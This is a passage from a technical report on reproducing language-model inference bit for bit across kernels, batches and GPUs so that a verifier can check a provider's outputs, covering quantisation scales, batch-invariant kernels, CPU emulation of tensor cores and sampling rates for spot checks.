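Chen then recorded the int8 codes going into every linear layer and gave both kernels the same codes and scales. With the models' own scales, the outputs were identical in only 8 of 196 layers of the smaller model and 10 of 252 layers of the larger one. About five outputs in a million differed, none by more than one bf16 spacing. With power-of-two scales, the outputs were identical in every layer of both models.

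Chen registered this prediction before comparing the kernels on the smaller model, but had already seen an earlier result on the same data for the larger one. Rounding every weight scale to the nearest power of two also worked on whole models, where the two kernels then produced the same text for all 8 prompts on the smaller model and all 16 on the larger.

### How a small difference grows

Five differences in a million were enough to change every text. To measure the effect one token at a time, Chen ran the same text through the 1.7B model with each kernel. The most likely next token differed at 769 of 16,384 positions, or 4.7%. Among the tenth of positions with the smallest margins between the top two logits, 34% changed. The rate reached zero only above a margin of about 9. Cooper and colleagues found a median shift of 0.063 between chips in bf16, so the differences in Chen's test must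 have grown a great deal as they passed through the model.

One likely cause is that each layer computes new activation scales from numbers that already differ between machines. Suppose the scale is an activation's largest entry divided by 127, and this entry is 12.5 on one machine and 12.5625, the next bf16 number, on another. A second entry is exactly 6.75 on both machines. Dividing it by the scale gives 68.58 on the first machine, which rounds to a code of 69, and 68.24 on the second, which rounds to 68. Both machines still compute their integer sums exactly, but every sum that uses this code differs between them by the weight code it is multiplied by, which can be as large as 128 in magnitude.

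In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, a follow-up to the first study, Chen (2026) reports that deliberately changing a single activation code moved some outputs by more than 360 bf16 spacings. The terms of these outputs nearly cancelled, so a small absolute change was a large relative one.

The first study also compared decode with prefill, which matters to any verifier who checks decoded text with a prefill pass. With the same kernel in both phases, 8.6% of tokens differed. Power-of-two scales reduced this to 2.9%. The remaining differences come from outside the int8 epilogue, but Chen could not trace them to a particular part of the model. Even with the new scales, SGLang, another inference program, matched vLLM's text on only one of eight prompts.

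### What power-of-two scales cost

The modified model in the first study was not fit for use because its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, was 157% higher than the original's. Chen had replaced the scales with powers of two but kept the old weight codes, which changed the weights. For example, a code of 100 with a scale of 0.003 represents a weight of 0.3. Rounding the scale to the nearest power of two, 2⁻⁸ (about 0.0039), changes that weight to 0.39.

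The follow-up study recomputed the codes from the original bf16 weights to suit the new scales. In the example, the code becomes 77, which represents 0.301. Chen tested the results on eight prompts, generating 64 tokens for each.

| Qwen3 model | Identical layers, ordinary scales | Identical layers, power-of-two scales | Identical texts, ordinary scales | Identical texts, power-of-two scales | Change in perplexity |
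|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 8 of 196 | 196 of 196 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | +0.32% |
| 8B | 10 of 252 | 252 of 252 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | −0.28% |
| 14B | not measured | not measured | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | +0.48% |

The apparent improvement at 8B is probably noise. The 90% confidence interval includes zero for the two smaller models but not for the 14B one, where it reaches 0.76%. Rounding a scale down can push the largest weights out of range, so Chen also tried always rounding up. This did slightly worse on the 1.7B model, raising perplexity by 0.54%, because larger scales round all the weights more coarsely. Speed was harder to measure because other jobs were running on the machine. In six tests of the 1.7B model, prefill ranged from 9.6% slower to 1.4% faster, and decode stayed within 2% of its original speed.

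These fixes would take little effort if the results hold up elsewhere, but the evidence is narrow. All of it comes from one author, who used one GPU model, one family of language models and one pair of int8 kernels. Chen looked for a second suitable pair in ten inference programs and found none. The layer tests used batches of 512 tokens, as in prefill, so only the short generated texts cover decode. The follow-up also withdraws an earlier claim that a tolerance of one spacing can show that two kernels are interchangeable, because deliberately faulty kernels passed the test.

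The argument for exact sums should apply to any chip with a non-saturating 32-bit integer accumulator. It does not cover the floating-point parts of the model, where different GPUs may still produce different results. The provider also has to serve the requantised model, whose weights differ slightly from the original's. A verifier cannot apply the method afterwards to outputs from a model with ordinary scales.

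### Fp8 and 4-bit floating-point sums

Fp8 numbers are the same size as int8 codes, but the hardware rounds as it adds their products. Khattak and Mikaitis found that Nvidia's Hopper and Ada chips, such as the H100 and L40S, keep 13 bits after the binary point when they align fp8 products. Blackwell chips such as the B200 keep 25. The H100 and B200 add 32 products per step, and the L40S adds 16.

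Suppose the first of 4,096 products is 1 and each of the others is 2⁻¹⁴. The exact total is almost 1.25. An H100 drops each small product because it falls one bit past the end of the window, so the total stays at 1. A B200 keeps them all and returns the exact total.

Software can change the H100's result. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) finds that, in a plain matrix multiplication kernel, the order of a sum depends on the number of products each instruction handles and on a setting called use_fast_accum, but not on tile sizes. The setting determines whether the products are added to the running total within the instruction, subject to its rounding, or in a separate addition afterwards. With a separate addition after each step, the small products in the example would first be added together, and the H100 would also return nearly 1.25.

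The choice of instruction also affects the arithmetic. When Khattak and Mikaitis used an older, more general instruction for fp8 on the H100 and B200, the chips converted the inputs to fp16 and used their fp16 circuits. These circuits keep 25 bits, but they split the products into two groups of alternate pairs. They also add the running total after the products and round that result to the nearest value.

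*FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler, 2026) reports that Nvidia describes the precision of Hopper's fp8 sums only as higher than half but lower than single precision, and gives no figure for the new matrix instructions on the B200 and B300. The paper's tests on a B200 found no rounding in fp8 sums of whole numbers up to 2²⁴.

Chen measured how often two fp8 implementations disagree on the RTX 4090. The share of differing outputs rose from 8.2% for sums of 512 products to 52.7% for sums of 32,768. The growth fits the curve

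$$1 - e^{-cK^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.52$$

Random rounding errors that partly cancelled each other would produce an exponent near one half. The differences also became larger, with the share that were at least two bf16 spacings growing from 8% to 33%. Over the same range of lengths, the two int8 kernels differed in at most 4 of 524,288 outputs, always by one spacing, with no visible growth.

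The two tests were not closely matched, since the fp8 test used 20 sets of random data and the int8 test used only one at each length. The RTX 4090 is an Ada chip, and fp8 sums may diverge less on Blackwell, which has a longer window.

Four-bit floating-point numbers are unusual because their sums can be exact. The usual format, E2M1, has only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. The product of any two is therefore a multiple of a quarter, and the largest product is 36, or 144 quarters. fp32 can represent every whole number of quarters up to 2²⁴ quarters, so it can hold the sum of up to 116,508 such products without rounding. Mazumder and colleagues use this to do exact integer arithmetic on 4-bit floating-point circuits, with every scale set to 1.

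Language models need other scales because FP4's largest value, 6, is too small for most of their numbers. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (Hu, Luschi and Balanca, 2026) describes the two main formats. MXFP4 gives each block of 32 values a power-of-two scale, while NVFP4 gives each block of 16 an fp8 scale and the whole tensor a further fp32 scale. Products from different blocks can differ greatly in size, so adding them may require rounding even when the scales are powers of two. Hu and colleagues identified a software model of NVFP4 matrix multiplication that matched the chip's order of addition and rounding in their tests.

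Hardware makers are moving towards floating-point formats with fewer than 8 bits. Mazumder and colleagues report that these are now the fastest formats on AI GPUs, and that Nvidia reduced the int8 speed of its B300. A provider who wants exact integer sums on such a chip may have to accept slower inference.

### Integer weights, floating-point sums

Many int4 models store only their weights as integers and keep their activations in 16-bit floating point. The kernel multiplies each weight's integer code by a scale, then multiplies the result by an activation. The integers save memory, but the sums are still in floating point, so their results depend on the order of addition, as they do in an unquantised model.

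Some kernels that unpack the weights also use atomic additions, which is why Cankaya got different results from run to run with a version of Qwen3 8B made with GPTQ, a popular method for making int4 models. The results varied only when Cankaya turned off the Marlin kernel and vLLM fell back on the exllama kernel. A version of the same model made with another method, AWQ, gave identical results on every run.

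A verifier therefore cannot tell from "Int4" or "GPTQ" in a provider's specification whether an exact re-run is possible. The verifier also needs the name of the kernel, which inference programs often select automatically when they load the model. According to Chen, these programs record the choice only in detailed debugging logs, and model descriptions omit it.

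## First answer: make every machine return the same bits

Suppose every honest machine running the promised model on a given input returns the same bits. The provider can then send a hash of its logits along with the text. A hash is a short string computed from data, and changing a single bit gives a completely different string. The verifier repeats the computation and compares the two hashes. The verifier doesn't have to estimate how much numerical noise is normal or decide how much to allow, and rounding never causes a false positive.

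Exact matching also makes cheating harder to hide. Cankaya considers a government that has agreed to limits on AI development and will break them wherever inspectors are unlikely to notice. If the inspectors accept small differences, the government could hide messages in a model's outputs, modify the software or add unreported requests to a batch, and blame rounding for any discrepancy. Statistical tests can limit how much information is hidden in the outputs but cannot reduce it to zero. If honest outputs always match exactly, any mismatch means the provider departed from the specification.

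The difficulty is getting honest machines to return the same bits. This is easiest when they use the same chip and differ only in the batches they process, harder with different chips from one manufacturer, and hardest with chips from different manufacturers.

### One type of chip, different batches

A batch-invariant kernel adds the terms of a request's sums in the same order however many other requests share the batch. Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations in the forward pass that add up long sums:

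- Normalisation adds the squares of an activation's entries. The new kernel gives each core whole activations, so it never splits a sum. Small batches leave some cores idle, but the operation is quick anyway.
- Matrix multiplication uses one tile size and one tensor-core instruction for every shape, and never uses split-K. This wastes work on small batches: an instruction built for 256 rows does mostly useless arithmetic when there are only 32.
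- Attention still splits long sequences among cores during decode, but the new kernel fixes the size of each part instead of choosing the number of parts to suit the load. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250. With a fixed size of 256, the new one always makes three parts of 256 and one of 232.

The attention kernel also adds new tokens to the key-value cache before computing attention, so cached and new tokens form a single sequence of blocks. Prefill and decode therefore give the same bits, and a verifier can check decoded text exactly with one prefill pass, which takes little compute. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detent* with kernels built on the same principle. They generated 512 answers with each of three models, recomputed the token probabilities from the finished texts, and got identical bits every time.

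Thinking Machines' matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than cuBLAS, but the slowdown for a whole server was larger. Answering 1,000 requests with Qwen3 8B took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than normal. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured a larger slowdown even for matrix multiplication alone. On one of Llama 3.1 8B's layers, the batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations a second, against 527 trillion for cuBLAS. They attribute the gap to the kernel's lack of split-K and of newer hardware features that cuBLAS uses.

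LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang based on these kernels. It was 34% slower than normal on average, with a range of 24 to 46% for the two faster attention libraries. The developers also had to change how SGLang divides long prompts. Suppose two prompts have 6,000 tokens each and the server can prefill 8,192 at a time. By default, it takes the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so where it cuts the second depends on the length of the first. The deterministic mode cuts only at multiples of 2,048, the size of an attention part. It also lets the user supply a sampling seed with each request.

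Xin and colleagues found a way to recover most of the lost speed. They observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the batch changes the result only because it affects which kernel the program picks. Their software, Detent, analyses the selection rules and fixes the few values through which batch size affects the choice. For one attention library running Llama 3.1 70B, it had to fix three of the 8,076 values in the selection procedure. Detent's latency per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of the standard programs, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM. Some of the worst ratios came from overloaded servers with growing queues. In two comparisons at loads that each mode could handle, the built-in modes still took at least twice as long as Detent.

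Detent's speed depends on how well its fixed values suit the traffic. Values tuned for short chats made one test with long documents take 4.17 times as long. The verifier must use the same values, since outputs match only between runs that share them. Some fp8 models also need a change to their quantisation, because they compute one activation scale for the whole batch, so a large activation in one request can change the codes for every request.

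DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built batch invariance into its own kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two attention kernels for decode. One computes a whole sequence on a single core, which is efficient when there are enough sequences to fill the chip. The other organizes the calculation differently but adds in the same order, so the server can switch between them without changing any bits of the output. The paper describes the overhead of batch-invariant decoding as negligible. DeepSeek also rejected cuBLAS and found that split-K cannot guarantee batch invariance. According to Cankaya, the language DeepSeek uses for its kernels follows the IEEE 754 rounding rules by default, and programmers have to request faster approximations explicitly.

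Tensor parallelism needs a separate fix. At release, SGLang's deterministic mode worked on two GPUs but not on more, because there is only one way to add two partial sums but several ways to group four. Even on two GPUs, a run might not match a run on one. According to Xin and colleagues, a set of kernels called TBIK solves this by using the same reduction tree for any number of GPUs. For example, a tree might add eight partial sums in pairs, then add the pairs, then add the two halves. With two GPUs, each computes one half. With four, each computes one pair, and they combine the pairs in the order the tree prescribes, so the additions are the same in both cases.

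### Ordinary kernels with fixed shapes

Most kernels use the same reduction order whenever their matrices have the same shape. Two systems use this fact to make selected requests reproducible without new kernels.

LLM-42, a system by Gond and colleagues, generates text normally and corrects it afterwards. After generating 32 to 64 tokens, it recomputes them in a pass of fixed shape, much as a verifier would. It releases the tokens that match. If one differs, it goes back to the last match and continues from there. This works because differences are rare. More than half of requests need no correction. Only requests that need determinism go through the extra pass, whereas with batch-invariant kernels, one such request slows down every request in its batch. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, SGLang produced 931 tokens a second normally and 415 when one request required determinism.

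*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) fixes the shapes in advance. Its main version pads every prompt in a batch to the same standard width, a multiple of 64 tokens, and always uses the same number of rows, so the other requests can change without affecting the protected one. A second version joins the prompts end to end, puts the protected request last, and uses filler to keep it in the same place. It then decodes that request alone.

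Qi and colleagues ran each request ten times, batched with different requests each time, on three types of GPU. The output texts matched in 53% of comparisons with ordinary padded batching and in all of them with BlockLock. BlockLock's main version took 5 to 7% longer than standard vLLM, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled the time. These tests used batches of four and short outputs. Padding added more overhead when prompt lengths varied a lot, reaching 44% in one group of requests. BlockLock's guarantee holds only for a fixed batch size on one type of chip with one version of the software.

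They also found that fixed shapes are not always enough. On an H100, one of Nvidia's attention libraries produced different texts for the same request, even when the request ran alone. At step 280 of one run, a logit fell from 24.625 to 24.5, a single bf16 spacing, and another token then had the highest logit. Switching to a different attention library fixed the problem. Thinking Machines and Cankaya had found the forward pass repeatable under fixed conditions, but a provider evidently has to test this for every library it uses.

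Making only some requests deterministic saves little if the verifier uses spot checks, because a provider who doesn't know which answers the verifier will check has to make all of them reproducible. LLM-42 performs worst in that situation. When Xin and colleagues adapted it to a newer version of SGLang and made every request deterministic, its median latency was 3.9 to 5.1 times Detent's. With only 2% of requests deterministic, its median latency was still 15 to 20% higher than Detent's.

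### Different Nvidia chips

All these methods use the chip's own arithmetic, so an A100 and an H100 can still return different bits. LayerCast, which Yuan and colleagues proposed, makes the differences smaller. It stores the weights of linear layers in bf16 but converts them to fp32 before each multiplication, and does all arithmetic in fp32. This uses 34% less memory than keeping everything in fp32.

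LayerCast usually gives the same text on different chips, but only because its errors are small. Cooper and colleagues measured how much the gap between the top two logits typically changes from one chip to another, and found that this change fell from 0.063 in bf16 to between 0.00002 and 0.00004 with LayerCast. In five of twelve combinations of model and benchmark, up to 0.51% of problems still got different texts on different chips. The logits were bit-identical across chips at no more than 4% of positions, because LayerCast still relies on cuBLAS.

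Their alternative, ReproFuse, also multiplies in fp32 but makes the reduction order depend only on the shape of the matrices. It follows four rules, and they switched each one off in turn to see what it contributed:

1. Use only the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, which follow IEEE 754, and never its tensor cores. With tensor cores, none of nine test multiplications matched on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The A100 and L40S agreed on all nine, as one would expect from their similar circuits, but the H100 differed every time. Turning tensor cores off in PyTorch, the usual machine-learning framework, made no difference to these kernels. The programmers had to do it for each operation.
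2. Do not autotune. ReproFuse has one configuration for decode and one for prefill, and uses them on every chip. When each chip chose its own configuration, two of the nine tests no longer matched. Giving up autotuning typically cost 1.4% in speed, and 22% in the worst case.
3. Split long sums in a fixed way and add the parts in a fixed order. A common method sets the number of parts according to the number of cores, which for one layer gave 2 parts on an A100, 8 on an L40S and 16 on an H100. ReproFuse uses only the length of the sum. When the researchers let cores add their parts with atomic additions, 50 runs usually gave 50 different results. Adding them in order gave one result and was slightly faster.
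4. Ignore the batch size. A request gets the same bits with up to 63 others in the batch. The result changes with one more, because the program then switches to its prefill configuration.

With all four rules in force, all seven test multiplications gave identical bits on the three chips, whereas none did with LayerCast. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast on full benchmarks, mainly because it reads the weights from memory in bf16 and converts them inside the chip, which halves the memory traffic.

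ReproFuse does not cover attention, normalisation, the encoding of token positions or sampling. The text still differed on only one problem in one of the twelve combinations, but the logits matched less reliably across chips. The A100 and L40S produced identical bits at 98.4% of positions, while either of them matched the H100 at only 9.6%. A verifier with an H100 could therefore compare texts with a provider who uses A100s, but their logit hashes would hardly ever match. Closing the gap would require an attention kernel that works in a fixed order and avoids each chip's built-in exponential tables. Power-of-two scales can make the linear layers of int8 models agree between kernels, but they leave the same gap in attention.

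### Different manufacturers

In principle, ReproFuse's approach works on any chip that follows IEEE 754, but Cooper and colleagues tested only Nvidia hardware and call getting the same bits from different manufacturers' chips an open problem. Engines that use only integer arithmetic have come closest to solving it.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes one such engine, tritify. It converts the weights once, before use, to integers of about 19 bits. The sums in matrix multiplication are then exact, whatever the order of addition. Tritify replaces the remaining floating-point functions with integer ones, using a routine for the inverse square roots in normalisation and lookup tables for the exponentials in attention. It also fixes the rounding rule and the width of every register, because integer programs can give different results on different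 machines if these are left unspecified.

Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights, produced the same hash of its logits on an Apple processor and an AMD one, which have different instruction sets. Karim also ran GLM-4.5-Air, which has 107 billion weights, across three machines, none of which had enough memory for the whole model. The hashes at all 46 layers matched those from a single machine that loaded the weights from disk in pieces.

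That run took more than ten minutes to produce a seven-word-piece answer, "The capital of France is Paris." Karim does not present the engine as a faster way to run models, and the other limits are just as serious:

- On graphics processors, Karim has shown matching bits only for a single matrix multiplication, on an Apple chip.
- The engine computes one activation scale for a whole tensor, so different batches, or prefill and decode, can give different bits.
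- The integer model is not quite the original. In a 512-token test of the small Qwen model, it preferred a different next token at three positions.

The evidence comes from a preprint by a company that sells services based on the engine. Karim notes that a smaller project, Barry's DetLLM, avoids the dependence on batches and has produced the same hash for Qwen3-0.6B on two generations of Nvidia GPU and on AMD, Intel and Apple processors. This is broader evidence that hardware from different manufacturers can produce the same output, though for a very small model.

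Matching bits do not by themselves expose a dishonest provider. Karim points out that a verifier also needs rules for choosing what to check and a way to stop the provider from changing its intermediate results afterwards. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, supply a procedure of this kind, developed at the company Gensyn. A client gives the same job to two or more providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee, who may be the client, settles the matter without repeating the whole job:

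1. The providers send hashes of their intermediate states, and the referee finds the first one that differs. They re-run that stretch with more frequent hashes until the dispute comes down to a single step.
2. For that step, they send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in the model. The referee checks these against the earlier hashes, so neither provider can change its account, and finds the first operation where the inputs agree but the outputs do not.
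3. The referee carries out that one operation and rejects the provider whose result is wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

One honest provider is enough for the client to get the right result. If every provider returns the same false answer, no dispute arises and the client accepts it. The client also has to pay for the job at least twice.

The procedure needs exact agreement, because otherwise a rounding difference between two honest providers would start a dispute in which the referee rejects one of them. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that performs floating-point operations in the same order on all hardware. Large matrix multiplications on various GPUs took up to 30% longer with RepOps than with Nvidia's library, and a Llama model with about a billion weights took around 60% longer on an A100. RepOps is intended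 for any hardware, but its operations are written in CUDA, which runs on Nvidia chips, so these results don't show that it works across manufacturers.

### Speed, tensor cores and agreed software

The most common objection to identical bits, lost speed, has become much weaker on a single type of chip. Between September 2025 and November 2026, the reported loss of speed fell from 62% with Thinking Machines' first kernels to between 4 and 17% with Detent, although the models and workloads were different. Fixing the order does not seem to make answers worse. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, Xin and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between Detent and SGLang's deterministic mode.

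Making different chips agree is still slow, because it means giving up the tensor cores. ReproFuse is faster than LayerCast, but LayerCast doesn't use them either. ReproFuse took 2.4 times as long as a tensor-core version of the same kernel on typical decode shapes, and 5.6 times as long in prefill. Cooper and colleagues argue that small-batch decode seldom uses a chip's full arithmetic power. For most layers in their test, the L40S was faster than the more expensive H100 because it has more arithmetic capacity outside the tensor cores. This is little help to a verifier, who saves money by checking decoded text in prefill, where the slowdown is greatest.

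Gond and colleagues also argue that determinism is unwelcome in creative work, where users want varied answers. Seeded sampling largely addresses this objection, because a new seed gives a new answer that the verifier can still reproduce. Their second objection, which is harder to answer, is that most standard kernels are not batch-invariant, so engineers have to write and maintain a second set for each new model and chip.

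Provider and verifier also have to use the same set. An honest provider who installs an update early could fail every check. Cooper and colleagues found that some kernel settings had no effect on their results, but they warn that this finding applies only to the software version they tested. In a market with many providers, everyone would have to agree on one version and upgrade together, or keep old versions available for checking old outputs.

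Supporters reply that not every machine on the market has to return the same bits. A provider can publish its chip type, software versions and fixed settings, and a verifier can rent a matching machine for the check. But Cankaya argues that special kernels are unnecessary once the verifier has a matching machine, because the provider can keep its ordinary kernels and record the batch size, one whole number for each forward pass.

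## Second answer: record the setup and replay it exactly

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, argued for this approach in June 2026. Ordinary inference software usually produces the same results under fixed conditions, so the provider only has to report those conditions for a verifier to repeat the computation and expect an exact match.

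### What the provider records

Cankaya lists five items:

1. The chip model, which determines how the tensor cores add and which built-in tables the chip uses for exponentials and square roots.
2. The exact weights, in the format the provider runs. Two 4-bit copies of one model contain different numbers if different methods produced them.
3. The parallel layout, meaning how many GPUs share the model and how they divide it. Prefill and decode may use different layouts, so the provider records both.
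4. The versions of all software, including the attention and quantisation libraries, and any custom kernels. Together with the shapes of the matrices, these determine the reduction order.
5. The batch size at each forward pass, which sets those shapes.

The first four items rarely change while a server is running, so the provider usually has to log only the batch size as it serves requests. If a server mixes phases, with one request still in prefill while others are in decode, the provider also has to log each request's phase and length. The list covers only what affects rounding, so a verifier who wants to reproduce the text also needs the sampling settings and the seed.

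Storing every activation would take far too much space. Cankaya suggests keeping a hash of just one, such as the last layer's output for the last token of a long text. Nearly everything the model computed feeds into that activation, so a change earlier in the computation is very likely to change the hash.

### Do ordinary runs repeat?

Cankaya's repeatability tests covered models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, in bf16, fp8, int8 and int4. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long, and Cankaya did not turn on the settings that force deterministic behaviour. When comparing decode under different conditions, Cankaya fed every run the same text so that one early difference could not change the text that later steps were computed from.

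Repeated runs gave identical bits except in the kernels with atomic additions and, as Qi and colleagues found, in one H100 attention library. Three mixture-of-experts models repeated exactly even with about 120,000 tokens of context, but Kimi K2 Thinking did not. Cankaya traced the variation to the kernel that unpacks its int4 weights.

In a further test, Qwen2.5-7B ran ten times on each of seven GPU products, and each product always reproduced its own activations. Two versions of the A100 matched each other. Two versions of the H100 matched each other and the newer H200, so a verifier with an H200 could have checked a provider with an H100. The A40 and A100 did not match, although both belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation. This contradicts Cankaya's claim that all the mismatches come from differences between chip generations, and it means the record has to name the exact product.

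### Replaying on a different chip

A verifier without a matching GPU could replay the run on a different GPU model and allow for some noise. Cankaya tested which false claims about the setup would still be detectable if the provider used an A100 and the verifier an H100. One test also covered the reverse. The table gives the difference between the provider's and the verifier's outputs, divided by the difference caused by the change of chip alone. A ratio near 1 means that the false claim can't be distinguished from hardware noise.

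| What the provider misreports | Ratio in prefill | Ratio in decode |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit format (AWQ or GPTQ) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention implementation | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size (1 to 17) | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Kernel for the same 4-bit weights | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each layer (1, 2 or 4) | 0.90 | not measured |

These results fit Cankaya's rough ranking of the causes, which puts number format at the top and batch size and tensor parallelism near the bottom. A verifier can therefore use another chip to check whether the provider used the promised number format, but needs an exact replay to confirm the batch size.

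Exact replay also gives up most of the saving from checking decoded text in prefill, because the verifier has to reproduce the additions that decode performed, using the same kernels and matrix shapes. Even on the same A100, a prefill pass could not reveal the batch size used in decode (a ratio of 0.98).

### Emulating a GPU in software

A verifier can get an exact match without a GPU by imitating every rounding step on an ordinary processor. The CPU program that Cankaya tested on Qwen3-4B is an emulator of this kind. It works as follows:

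1. It adds each block of products as the tensor core would, with a separate profile for each type of chip.
2. It takes the blocks in the same order as the GPU's kernel, and it rounds to bf16 wherever the GPU would write a bf16 result to memory.
3. It looks up special functions in tables. Cankaya ran the GPU's exponential instruction on every possible 32-bit input and saved the answers in a 4-gigabyte file.
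4. For normalisation, it copies the order in which PyTorch adds the squares. It also copies a change made by Nvidia's compiler, which replaces a division with multiplication by a reciprocal.
5. For attention, it follows FlashAttention-2, a widely used kernel, one block of earlier tokens at a time.

The last step was the hardest. Attention gives each earlier token a score $s_t$ and a weight proportional to its exponential. To keep the exponentials from overflowing, the kernel subtracts the highest score so far, $m$, and it keeps a running sum $\ell$ of the weights. After block $j$,

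$$m_j = \max\bigl(m_{j-1},\ \max_t s_t\bigr), \qquad \ell_j = 2^{\,m_{j-1}-m_j}\,\ell_{j-1} + \sum_t 2^{\,s_t-m_j}$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens in the block. The kernel uses powers of two because the chip has an instruction for them, and it scales the scores to suit. If the highest score rises from 3 to 5, the kernel multiplies the old sum by 2⁻², or a quarter, before adding the new terms. A rise of 2.3 gives a factor that isn't a power of two, so the multiplication rounds. The places where one block ends and the next begins therefore affect the result.

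The kernel updates the attention output in the same way and divides it by $\ell$ at the end. The compiler merges the rescaling of $\ell$ with the first addition, so the chip rounds once instead of twice. The tensor core adds new products directly to the running output, and the size of that output affects which bits of the products are kept.

The emulator matches attention blocks exactly, as it does feed-forward blocks. It matched all 71 million values that Cankaya compared for an attention block run on an A100 with 4,000 tokens. A full pass through the model's 36 layers on an A100 also gave no differences.

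Most of these comparisons used kernels from CUTLASS, Nvidia's open-source library. PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, which is closed-source and can add numbers in a different order. On an L40 with 256 tokens, the two libraries produced different results for 71% of the values in one matrix product, usually by one or two spacings. Cankaya therefore queried cuBLAS for the kernel it would use for each matrix shape and stored the results in a catalogue. Building a catalogue for a given model and chip takes minutes, and its kernels use only four patterns of addition.

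This worked except on the H100 with short inputs. At 100 tokens, 37.9% of the values in one matrix product were wrong because cuBLAS had used a kernel from an undocumented family called nvjet. Cankaya treats this as an edge case because the errors disappear at 250 tokens. They could be far more common in decode, where a matrix has only as many rows as the batch has requests. The published emulator test results are listed by sequence length, as in prefill, with no separate result for decode.

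Researchers at Georgia Tech and Meta have since found a way to recover the hidden summation orders, described in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. They set every term of a sum to zero except a tiny number and a neighbouring pair, 1024 and −1024. The pair cancels out, but if 1024 is added to a partial sum that already holds the tiny number, rounding erases it. In one test, they put the tiny number first in a sum of 576 terms and moved the pair along. The output stayed at zero until the pair reached position 192, where the tiny number survived, evidently because the kernel had started a new partial sum there.

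Kernels written with this method matched cuBLAS on 110,753 of 110,813 matrix shapes on Nvidia's GB300. The other 60 exposed a bug in an nvjet kernel, which leaves the last few terms out of some long sums. A sum of 8,648 products, for example, can lose the last eight. Which sums lose terms depends on the chip and the library version, so an exact replay has to reproduce the bug. On the H100, the kernels matched in 99.8% of comparisons, and the same bug accounts for the mismatches. The new kernels run on GPUs and cover attention only in theory, but a CPU emulator could use the summation orders they reveal.

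### Hawkeye

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower CPU emulator that reproduces tensor-core matrix products from three Nvidia generations (Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper) in fp16, bf16 and fp8. Its results matched the chips' on 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices and on products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. The emulator does not cover attention, and the researchers have not yet built it into a complete model.

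They say that a verifier needs to know only which GPU the provider used. This is true for a single tensor-core instruction, but their tests used kernels they had written themselves. A provider's library may split long sums differently, so the verifier also needs to know the kernel's summation order, as in Cankaya's emulator.

One example in the paper doesn't fit the paper's findings. Adding 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001 reportedly gives 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. In the paper's model, the two chips behave alike, and both would drop the small terms. An H100 keeps one more bit and would return about 0.0020, so the example may name the wrong chip.

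Hawkeye takes 41 to 53 seconds to compute one 4,096 × 4,096 product on an Apple M4 Pro, a personal computer processor, or about three billion operations a second. Running 4,096 tokens through Llama 3.1 8B takes roughly as much arithmetic as 480 such products, so Hawkeye would need between six and seven hours for the matrix products alone. Badash and colleagues reply that a verifier has to repeat a computation only once and can tolerate a slow check.

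### How many records to check

Slow replay is affordable only if a small sample is enough. Suppose a share $p$ of the provider's records is false. A randomly chosen record is honest with probability $1-p$, so $k$ independent choices all miss the false ones with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If 0.1% of records are false and the verifier checks 3,200 of them, it catches at least one false record with probability 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 0.96. This result doesn't depend on how many records the provider has, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. For 95% confidence, the verifier needs about $3/p$ checks, where $p$ is the fraction of records that are false. If false records are ten times rarer, it needs ten times as many checks.

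The formula assumes that every false record fails its check and that the verifier chooses records independently. Cankaya's 3,200 sequences come from 50 batches of 64, so if a provider falsifies whole batches, the verifier has made only 50 independent choices. The chance of catching a provider that falsifies 0.1% of its records then falls to about 5%. The verifier should instead take each sequence from a different batch. This need not take an emulator more computation, because the content of neighbouring requests doesn't affect the result. The emulator can compute one request as part of a batch of 64 and skip the other 63, whereas a real GPU would have to fill those places.

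Cankaya estimates the computation needed to check a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, with 6,000 tokens in each sequence. Checking 3,200 sequences takes 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which three large server processors could do in a day at 60% of their peak speed. Cankaya would multiply the number of processors by at least ten to allow for the emulation, which gives about 30.

By Cankaya's figures, a larger check of 32,000 sequences with 100,000 tokens each would take 275 processors running at peak speed. At 60% of peak speed, it would take about 460, or 4,600 with the tenfold allowance. These estimates leave out the multiplications within attention, which would account for most of the computation at that length in a standard model.

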